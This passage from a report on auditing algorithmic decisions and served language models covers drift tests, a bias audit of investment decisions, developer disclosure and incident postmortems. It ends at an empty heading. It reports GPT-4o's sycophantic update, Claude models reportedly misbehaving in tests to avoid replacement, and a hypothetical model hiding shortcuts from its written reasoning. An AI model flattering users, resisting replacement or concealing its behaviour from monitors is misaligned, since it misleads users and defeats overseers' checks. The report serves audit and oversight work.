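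Random audits also compete for staff with audits that bring in more money. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal year 2025, as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other employees. *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026) reports that the IRS has also delayed its new estimate of unpaid tax, which relies on the random audits. The estimate for 2022 was still the latest in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). The delay alone doesn't show that the random audits have stopped.

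### Is it fair to leave people out?

An office could make a later audit much easier by deciding a random share of cases without the model from the start. Many officials would object that this is unfair, because public bodies are supposed to treat similar cases alike, and who received the model's benefits or suffered its harms would depend on chance.

One argument for leaving some claims unscored is that the office often doesn't know whether scoring helps, so it can hardly claim that people lose out without it. This is convincing for an untested fraud model. It is much weaker for a hospital alarm that trials have shown to save lives, so the hospital should compare two versions of the alarm instead of switching it off for some patients.

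A lottery is also easier to justify when places are scarce. The Dutch benefits agency uses an algorithm to find parents who may need a personal adviser. If 800 parents had nearly the same score and the agency had places for only 500, 300 would miss out however it chose. A lottery would be at least as fair as choosing alphabetically, and it would let the agency find out whether the advice prevented debt.

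Random checks raise the opposite concern, because they burden people whom nobody suspects. In the example of 300 checks, the office would investigate 294 honest claimants. It already investigates 700 honest claimants a year because the model flags them, and without random checks it can't know whether a better model would spare some of them. That justifies a modest number of random checks, provided the office keeps paying claimants while it investigates them. Elzayn and colleagues note that the IRS typically freezes refunds during an audit, which can put the poorest taxpayers under financial strain.

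Much of the objection doesn't apply to a retrospective audit, because studying past decisions withholds nothing from anyone. The threshold of 70, the neighbouring region's late purchase and the investigators' rota all came about for administrative reasons. An office can also run a new model silently for a few months, as some hospitals did with the Epic sepsis model, to test its predictions before anyone acts on them. A silent run can't measure the effects of acting on those predictions.

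### When no design works

Sometimes none of these comparisons is available. All the offices may have started using the model on the same day, kept only "high" and "low" instead of exact scores, let managers assign cases as they saw fit, and never checked an unflagged claim. A model can also affect offices that haven't adopted it yet. If news of it deterred false claims throughout the country, those offices would benefit too, and a comparison with them would understate the model's effect.

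The auditor may then try to estimate fraud among unchecked claims from checked claims with similar features. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for getting a single figure from this method. First, among claims with the same recorded features, whether a claim was checked must be unrelated to whether it was fraudulent. This fails if investigators acted on tips they didn't record. Second, every kind of claim must have had some chance of being checked. The benefits office doesn't meet this condition, because claims scoring below 70 had no chance of being checked.

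Collecting more flagged claims won't help, because even a hundred thousand more would include none that scored 40. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the cases people find easiest to rule out never appear among those with known outcomes.

The auditor can still estimate a range, which depends on openly stated assumptions. Without any assumptions, the auditor can conclude only that the benefits office's model caught between 3 and 100 percent of fraud. If the auditor assumes that fraud was no more common among unflagged claims than among flagged ones, then at most 30 percent of the 9,000 unflagged claims, or 2,700, were fraudulent, and the model caught at least 10 percent of fraud. Critics can accept or reject that assumption, but nobody can test it with the office's records.

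## Repeated tests of language models served by their developers

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI assistant to summarise claimants' files. An auditor who does not have the model's weights cannot rerun earlier versions of it, and can only send the assistant the same requests on different dates and compare the answers.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. OpenAI had never disclosed when or how it updated the models. Because the researchers knew the versions were different, their results show that an update can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but not that a supposedly fixed version had changed. They also measured how often one version gave a different answer when asked the same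 question again, and got rates of 2.8 and 7.0 percent. An auditor needs such figures to judge whether a difference between two dates is larger than the variation between repeated queries.

### How to tell a change from chance

Suppose an auditor sends the office's assistant one fixed prompt 1,000 times in January, asking whether an invented file contains grounds for a closer check. It answers "yes" 620 times. In June the same prompt gets 560. The model's random choice of words would make the two counts differ a little even if nothing had changed. The standard test divides the gap between the two shares by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

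z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ is 0.62, p₂ is 0.56, p is the overall share of 0.59, and n₁ and n₂ are both 1,000. Dividing the gap of 0.06 by its standard error of 0.022 gives a z of about 2.7. If the model had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about six times in 1,000. With only 100 requests on each date, and 62 and 56 yeses, z would be about 0.9, and chance would produce such a gap about four times in ten.

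The formula accounts only for randomness in the model's choice of words. Other requests that the server processes at the same time can also affect an answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore starts with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. If two samples from one January afternoon differ by 50 yeses, the June result is weak evidence of a change.

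A thousand answers about one file are also weak evidence about other files. Kaplan writes each test question in six wordings but counts the question as the unit of evidence, because answers to the six wordings tend to be correlated. The benefits office's auditor would likewise learn more from making ten requests about each of 100 files than from making 1,000 requests about one file.

Kaplan also recommends that anyone who finds no change state how large a change the test could have missed. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026), for example, tested a fixed snapshot of GPT-5.4 on the same 164 programming tasks in April and May 2026 and again in August. The snapshot solved 93 percent the first time and 92 percent the second, and only four tasks had a different result. This is good evidence against a large change in that skill. However, the 95 percent confidence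 interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 1, and the tasks can't show whether the snapshot had started to treat people differently.

False alarms become more likely as the auditor runs more tests. If the auditor uses nine unrelated prompts and counts any result with a p-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37 percent. The Holm correction deals with this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. With nine prompts, the p-value of 0.006 from the January and June comparison would become 0.057, just above the threshold.

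Testing every day causes the same problem, since a 5 percent threshold would produce about 18 false alarms a year. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values, which let an auditor check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. Suppose the assistant answers "yes" 62 percent of the time at the start and the auditor wants to detect a fall to 56 percent. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.56 ÷ 0.62 (about 0.90) after every yes and by 0.44 ÷ 0.38 (about 1.16) after every no. If the true rate is still 62 percent, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. If the rate has fallen to 56 percent, the score typically reaches 20 after about 400 answers. A real test must also allow for error in the starting figure of 62 percent.

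Many audits use a second language model to grade the answers, and this judge can change too. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. If the judge starts to grade those items differently, it has changed. Even a fixed version of a judge can vary between runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed 5.2 percent of its verdicts on one benchmark when the researchers ran it again, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 3.6 percent.

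### One investment prompt over 13 months

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated an audit of bias in decisions about people. He prompted the model to act as a venture capitalist, read a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, and decide whether to invest and how many euros. The pitches differed only in the founder's name, pronouns and university.

The 36 names represent two genders and six origin groups. Founders studied at an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or at a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Pairing each name with each university gives 216 founders. For each pitch, each model evaluated every founder 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model.

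| Date | Models | Pitches | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |

By September 2026, Facchini could repeat the test on only one of the four original models, the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which OpenAI still offered. Google had shut down gemini-2.0-flash, and Mistral had retired mistral-large-2411. Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used.

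The table gives the nine effects that Facchini measured for this model. Each is a difference in average investment divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. In September 2025, for example, graduates of elite universities received €16,950 more on average, or 0.47 standard deviations.

| Effect on the amount | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
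| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in Britain | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

*The comparison for names is with White American names, and for countries with US universities.*

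A joint test of all nine effects found that the pattern had changed between the two Septembers (p = 0.005). The elite-university effect fell to 0.37, or €12,966. In an exploratory analysis, Facchini found that almost all of this fall came from the US universities. Harvard graduates' advantage over Utah graduates shrank from about €29,300 to €17,600, while the gaps in Britain and China hardly changed.

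The evidence for any single effect is weaker. When Facchini counted every call as separate evidence, several changes remained statistically significant after the Holm correction, including those for French names and elite universities. None did when each of the 36 names counted as one piece of evidence. This stricter test is the right one for a claim about French founders in general, because the audit used only six French names. If the model happens to treat the name Michel Bernard unfavorably, a thousand more answers about him won't show how it treats other French people.

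Several moderate shifts can be unlikely together even if each alone could be due to chance, so the joint result doesn't contradict the individual ones. But the joint result is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.005 suggests. Facchini used a bootstrap, a resampling method, to correct the individual tests for the small number of names, but apparently didn't correct the joint test. Joint tests of this kind tend to give false positives when there are few groups. Facchini also reports choosing the hypothesis after collecting the data from both Septembers.

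In the October repeat, no effect for gpt-4.1 changed detectably over those five weeks, and the elite-university effect moved by only 0.01. The change over the year was therefore probably more than ordinary variation between runs, though a single repeat can't show how large that variation usually is.

### Successors and five-week repeats

An organisation that used one of the retired models would probably have moved to its successor. Facchini compared four pairs of old and new models and found that the pattern of nine effects differed in every pair. The elite-university effect alone could look very different depending on the unit.

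| Original and successor | Gap in euros | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.6-sol | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| gemini-2.0-flash and gemini-3.7-flash | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 |
| mistral-large-2411 and mistral-large-2512 | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 |

Mistral's gap shrank in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, because the new model's amounts varied much less. Auditors who want to compare results over time should therefore store the individual answers, not just the published effect size. For three of the pairs, a year also passed between the two measurements. Only the OpenAI models were tested on the same day, and the change in their elite-university gap was not statistically significant after correction.

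DeepSeek's was the only change in the elite-university gap that remained significant after correction across all four pairs. The old model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, however, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at those amounts would have reported an improvement.

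Facchini concludes that the whole class of models has the bias, but that evidence about its size applies only to one model on one date. The elite-university effect was positive in all 16 tests with the original pitch. In October it held up in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all involved gpt-5.6-sol. But Facchini chose this effect partly because it was large and present in every model, so other biases may not last as well. For example, the advantage for French names in gpt-4.1 disappeared within the year.

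Facchini tested five models in September 2026 and again in October, each under the same identifier both times. Three showed no change that survived correction. Claude Fable 5.1's elite-university effect rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and this change survived even the strict test by name. The effect for gpt-5.6-sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run. Facchini therefore treats that model as unstable instead of concluding that it changed between the two dates.

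Even Claude's result is hard to interpret. The first fifth of its October run took 48 minutes and the rest took 18, so the way the model was served may have changed partway through. With one repeat per model, Facchini can't say whether the rise was a lasting change or noise. An auditor could better distinguish the two by testing on several days around each date and mixing the order of the founders, which Facchini's program ran in blocks.

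### Changed serving or a replaced model

Facchini distinguishes two ways the answers returned under a model identifier can change. In version drift, the provider serves the same model differently, for example with a new safety filter, different default settings or different hardware. In product drift, the provider removes the model or offers another one under the same name.

In October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, an example of product drift. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and at their peak affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The model had not been replaced, but some users received worse answers for weeks.

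An auditor can't tell from the answers alone whether the developer changed the model or something around it. Suppose the assistant's "yes" rate falls from 62 to 56 percent. The developer may have added an instruction that makes the same model more cautious, or may have switched to a new model that says yes 56 percent of the time. Either change would produce the same counts. More prompts might make one explanation seem more likely, but the auditor sees only the combined effect of the model and everything around it. Facchini therefore claims only that the answers returned under the identifier had changed.

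Knowing why the assistant summarised someone's application badly helps in finding out who else received similar answers, though the cause may not matter much to that person. A new model would normally affect every request, while a fault on some servers might affect one customer in six.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found another case in which a model's behavior changed while its identifier stayed the same. Huang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 moral dilemmas in June and August 2026. With the model's written reasoning switched off, the influence of option order roughly halved, while the effect of asking "do you approve?" instead of "do you oppose?" stayed the same to three decimal places. The model also began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary care, and an audit that measured only the effect of the question's wording would have missed both changes.

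The estimate that the order effect halved comes from just 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons gave falls of 41 to 48 percent. Huang found no notice of a change and could not identify the cause. Anthropic may well have kept its commitment to leave the weights fixed, since the change could have been in the serving software, which the commitment doesn't cover.

A model's settings can also hide a change in its behavior. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on different mixtures of correct and harmful medical advice. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a version trained only on correct advice until 90 percent of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An auditor should therefore test the setting the office uses, and preferably the other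 one too.

In September 2025, Facchini's collection program didn't save the model name returned with each answer, which makes the cause harder to establish. Billing records support the identities of the Google, Mistral and DeepSeek models, but OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. For gpt-4.1, the only model tested a year apart, the evidence is the program's code, which requested the right identifier. The prompt files from both years are identical, so a change in wording can't explain the result.

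The later waves recorded both the model name requested and the name returned, and the two always matched. This helps rule out mistakes in the auditor's program and declared substitutions, but not a change in how a model was served, because the returned name was also the same in both of Claude's runs.

### Cheaper tests for frequent use

A full audit like Facchini's is too slow and expensive to run every hour, but an auditor can use a cheaper test to find out when to repeat it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the model the single letter "x" and requests only one token, the word or word fragment that would begin its answer. Some services also return log probabilities, which give the model's probability for each of several possible tokens. These contain much more information than the token itself.

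The log probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers collect several responses from each period and average them. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the averages:

S = (1/m) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here m is the number of tokens, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods. If one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.7 and another's from −1.6 to −1.5, S is (0.2 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.15. The software then repeatedly shuffles all the responses into two random groups. If random groups almost never produce an S as large as the real one, the two periods probably differ.

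The researchers compared this test with two others on five small open models that they had altered slightly. The table gives each test's AUROC for telling altered models from unaltered ones.

| Test | AUROC | Yearly cost of hourly testing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

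They then tested 189 endpoints, each a single model at a single provider, every hour for more than four months. With so many tests, a normal threshold would have produced many false alarms, so they required S to exceed 1.0 and to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Smaller changes could have gone unnoticed at any endpoint because the threshold was so strict.

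Nobody confirmed the suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply to the researchers, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The test requires the provider to return log probabilities, and 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter returned them.

The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's answers. It looks for border inputs, which are short prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same first token.

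Suppose a model begins its answer to a border input with "Yes" half the time and "No" the other half. Three later answers would all agree by chance a quarter of the time. With five such inputs, the three answers to each input would all agree by chance only about once in 1,000 checks, so an auditor who sees this can conclude that the model has very probably changed. The researchers use five inputs with three answers each, and compare them with 50 earlier answers to each input. Hourly testing at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $2.20 a year.

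Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes at eight. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. This match confirms that the method detects real replacements, but the causes of the other changes remain uncertain.

These tests can detect changes that may not matter to a claimant. New hardware could break a tie between two words without affecting any summary that the benefits office receives. *You've Changed* (2025) uses longer generated texts to detect changes, and notes that its method can't show that a change in the model caused a problem in a particular application. If one of these tests detected a change, the benefits office would have reason to rerun a test that uses realistic claimant files.

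A provider could also try to hide a change by recognising the test prompts and answering them with the old model. Chauvin and colleagues consider this risky for the provider because other prompts could expose the inconsistency.

### No later substitute for a missing baseline

All these comparisons need answers from before the change. An auditor who first tests the assistant in December 2026 can detect later changes, but can't tell whether it changed in 2025. Two tests can also show that a change happened between them, but not when. Facchini's results for gpt-4.1 leave a 12-month period in which the change could have happened, while daily tests could narrow that to about a day.

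The auditor may find a makeshift baseline in the benefits office's records. If the office kept the files, instructions and settings it sent to the assistant in 2024, and the developer still offers a model under the same identifier, the auditor can resend them and compare the new summaries with the old ones. Most files will have only one old summary, so the auditor would need many files to tell a real change from random variation.

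If the developer has withdrawn the model, the auditor has only the old summaries. They may show that the assistant mentioned possible fraud more often for claimants with foreign names. But the auditor can no longer look for border inputs, or change only the name in a file to see whether the summary changes too, as Facchini did with founders.

Customers may have little time to run a last test before a model is shut down. Facchini read the public policies of five developers and Together AI and found promised notice periods of zero to six months. Google states no minimum for stable versions, Together AI promises two to three weeks, Anthropic 60 days, and OpenAI and Mistral six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised and actual notice, customers got three months instead of six, although OpenAI's policy permits shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI plans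 to shut down gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on 14 January 2027.

Models with published weights are a partial exception. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a served model with a reference copy that the auditor can run, so the auditor doesn't need earlier answers from the service. An auditor with enough hardware could still run DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights DeepSeek has published. That would show how the model itself behaves, but Together AI may have served it with different software or settings in September 2025.

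Someone has to save a closed model's answers while the model is available. *ChatLog* (2023) saved monthly and daily collections of ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks. An auditor can still compare those answers with a current model's answers to the same questions, but can't ask the ChatGPT of 2023 a new question.

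## What frontier developers disclose and keep

An auditor who has no old answers from a closed model depends on the model's developer. The developer may have published test results when it released the model, which are easy to get but hard to connect to the model that customers used. It may also still have old weights, logs and training records, and it decides who sees them.

### What nine developers publish

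In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine developers that sell access to their models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They used 29 questions, such as whether a customer can request a version that won't silently change, how much notice the developer gives before retiring a model, and whether it repeats its safety tests after an update. A developer got credit only for what an outsider could find in public documents or through ordinary access to the model. Four more questions applied only to hosts, and the researchers scored seven hosts, including Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure and Together AI.

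Developers scored an average of 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Meta's hosted service was partly closed to the public during the study, so its low score may partly reflect what the researchers couldn't inspect. The answers to individual questions are more useful to an auditor than the totals.

| What Abraham and Bucknall looked for | Developers, out of nine |
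|---|---|
| Identifiers that include a version or date | 9 |
| Published safety figures, such as refusal rates | 7 |
| Comparisons of safety between successive versions | 6 |
| A documented way to request a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Terms of service that allow outside benchmarking | 3 |
| A public list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names a fixed snapshot customers can request | 1 |
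| A usage policy tied to particular model versions | 0 |
| A way to check that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, justified the scores, but didn't score the developers independently. A second rater might well have scored benchmarking differently. Of the six developers marked down for their terms, only Cohere mentions benchmarking explicitly. The other five restrict competing uses of their services, and Abraham and Bucknall judged that these clauses could plausibly cover benchmarking too. A more lenient rater could have given those five credit, raising the total from three developers to eight.

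The two zeros are more reliable because the researchers tried to disprove each one, searching technical documents, archived web pages and the appendices of safety reports for a counterexample. The zeros don't measure a company's internal records, though. A developer could keep a perfect internal log of which weights it tested and served and still score zero because it doesn't share the log.

### Where the chain of custody breaks

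Abraham and Bucknall took the latest published safety evaluation for each of nine developers and tried to trace it to the model then available. The evaluation had to give the model's unique identifier, customers had to be able to request the model by that identifier, and the methods had to be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. They found no complete chain of custody at any of the developers.

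GPT-5 was among the best-documented models examined. OpenAI published a 40-page system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) that includes safety scores for several variants. The tested systems are listed as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but customers request dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores.

Suppose the benefits office used gpt-5-2025-08-07 to summarise files in the autumn of 2025, and a claimant later disputes whether anyone had tested it properly. The auditor might guess from the date in the identifier that this was a launch version and that the scores apply to it. The guess could easily be right, but the auditor can't confirm it. OpenAI's usage policies don't help either, because they cover the whole service and not a particular snapshot.

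Chatbot users know even less about which version of a model they used. Seven of the nine developers run both a chatbot and a service for business customers, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses at a given time.

Anthropic came closest to a complete chain. It states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which has a fixed identifier. But some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Taking the highest result is a cautious way to estimate risk, but it doesn't show an auditor how the released model behaved. And a customer whose request returns the right identifier still has to trust the company that the right model answered.

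The same model can also behave differently depending on which company serves it. By default, Microsoft's Azure runs GPT-5 models with content filters that OpenAI's own service does not apply. Together AI serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with its weights stored at reduced precision, and discloses which precision it uses. Reducing precision saves memory and can slightly change the model's answers. Groq serves the same weights but doesn't disclose the precision.

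Auditors may find a retired model at another host, which is useful, but these differences complicate the test. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it for another 143 days, until 10 September. An auditor could still have tested the model on Bedrock during that time, but would not have known whether Anthropic's customers had received the same answers.

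Replicate, one of the hosts, already offers much of what is missing elsewhere. It labels each deployed version with a content hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Old versions remain available, so an evaluator who records the hash in March can request exactly that version in December. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that fixed links between tests and served models are technically possible and that other companies simply don't offer them. An auditor who can't download the files and recalculate the hash still has to trust Replicate to run the version that matches it.

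Cryptography may eventually remove the need to trust developers about which model produced an answer. In *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that users can't currently check which model answered them, and presented a prototype, FlashProve. A developer using it first publishes a commitment, a 6.5-megabyte file that fixes which weights it is using without revealing them. It can then attach to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. If the developer also put the commitment in its system card, an auditor could use a saved answer and its proof years later to check that the answer came from the tested weights. The proof wouldn't cover a separate filter that stopped a request before it reached the model.

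Producing proofs still takes too much computing for developers to prove every request. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens took about 17 seconds, which is fast enough for an auditor. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much capacity on the processors that run the model as ordinary serving did, and 94 times at the heaviest load. At the lower figure, proving one request in 1,000 would add about 7 percent to a developer's processor use.

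### Weights, conversations and instructions

The scorecard has no question about what developers store after they retire a model. The companies' own announcements are the best evidence for some of this.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its models after retirement. The promise, as quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*, covers all publicly released models, and all models put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. Anthropic was worried that models might misbehave to avoid being replaced, as some Claude models had done in tests. It also mentioned the users who value a particular model, the research that becomes impossible without it, and the possible welfare of the models. Auditing was not a stated reason.

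The commitment could still matter a great deal to auditors. Anthropic says it has historically deprecated most of its models about a year after release, so a model an office adopted in 2024 has probably left normal service. Claude Opus 3, for example, came out in early 2024. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives its retirement date as 5 January 2026 and describes it as the first model to go through the full retirement process, which includes interviewing the model about being retired. Because the weights still exist, a replay is possible in principle.

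Anthropic has promised to store retired models but not to provide access to them, and it decides whether outsiders can test them. An exact replay would also need the old serving software and settings. The promise would end if the company closed.

Developers keep conversations for much shorter periods, though a lawsuit can force them to keep the data longer. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York, hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI said that it normally removes a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it, and business customers' requests and answers after 30 days. The order didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or to customers whose contracts allow no storage at all. OpenAI's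 duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, and it returned to its usual practice but still held some data from April to September.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) changed how long the company keeps consumer conversations. It keeps them for five years if the person allows it to train models on them, and otherwise applies a 30-day retention period. Five years is long enough for many retrospective audits, but the conversations would come only from people who agreed to training, who may use the model differently from everyone else.

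The rule for business customers matters most for the invented benefits office. If its assistant ran on OpenAI's models under the normal terms, OpenAI had deleted its copy of a March 2024 summary by the end of April. The office can't expect the developer to fill gaps in the office's files. Many claimants would be glad the copies were deleted, since the files contain their incomes, addresses and family circumstances.

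Records of system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer or customer adds to each conversation, are patchier. Anthropic publishes dated versions of the main prompt for its Claude apps, but these don't apply to requests from business customers' own software. Abraham and Bucknall didn't score system prompts because outsiders can't inspect the ones in use. Eight of the nine developers publish a changelog, but only two flag safety-relevant changes in it. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently keep much better internal records of changes, because both have used them to work out what went wrong.

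### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it much too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to adjustments meant to improve the model's default personality. A few days later it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which described how it had trained and tested the update, decided to release it and then withdrawn it.

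| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24 April | Began to release the update |
| 25 April | Completed the release |
| 27 April, late evening | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| 28 April | Began a return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Even this timeline can't always show which version a person used. On 28 April, some users had the new model with a revised prompt while others already had the old model back. A small number had received the new model before 24 April because OpenAI included them in an A/B test, which compares how users respond to two versions. To investigate a complaint about advice from 23 April, an auditor would need a record of which version answered that request.

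OpenAI used its training records to explain the cause. During this kind of training, the developer rates the model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make higher-rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. It called this an early assessment and gave no measurements to support it. A firmer answer would require retraining the model with one change left out at a time, which is possible only if the company still has the data and code.

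The account of the decision to release the model depends on a record of testers' informal impressions. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the tests that could hold up a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. If the company had kept only the scores, a later auditor would have concluded that nobody had noticed a problem.

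OpenAI told users little about the sycophantic GPT-4o update at the time. It expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it proactively, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. The update was one of five major ones to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and it is unusually well documented because its failure was public.

### Faults outside the model

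In August and September 2025, faults unrelated to training degraded some of Claude's answers. Anthropic had identified the causes by 12 September and published a technical account on 17 September, according to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025). The account, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), describes three separate faults in the systems that serve Claude. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests from 5 August, until a routine change on 29 August made it worse, and it peaked at 16 percent on 31 August.

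Anthropic needed records of which kind of server had handled each request to calculate those shares, and a history of changes to its serving systems to find the starting dates. Neither requires reading users' conversations. Working out how the answers had got worse was harder, because Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can look at conversations, especially those that users haven't reported. The company's own tests had also missed the problem users were complaining about.

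A second series of complaints, in the spring of 2026, concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the company traced them to three unrelated changes in the product around the model. Each change affected different users at different times, so people described different symptoms. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of one change, from 26 March, which was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

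People had been getting worse help for weeks, but the model's weights hadn't changed, and neither had the service that business customers use. An auditor who reran the archived model would have found nothing wrong with it. To explain the complaints, the auditor would have needed the history of the surrounding software, with its dates and version numbers.

A mistake in training can be just as hard to find from only part of the record. Suppose a developer penalizes a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applies the penalty to its written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. The model might then mention shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them.

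An auditor who had only an archive of the model's written reasoning would see fewer shortcuts and might report that the training had worked. To find the mistake, the auditor would also need records of what the model did, and the settings of the training run, since the reasoning might not reveal that a penalty had shaped it.

OpenAI and Anthropic each investigated themselves and chose what to publish. Complaints or other feedback from users also helped uncover the faults at both companies. If a fault makes an assistant slightly harsher about certain claimants, the investigators who read its summaries may never notice, and then nobody will ask the developer to explain it.

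### What METR could see at Anthropic

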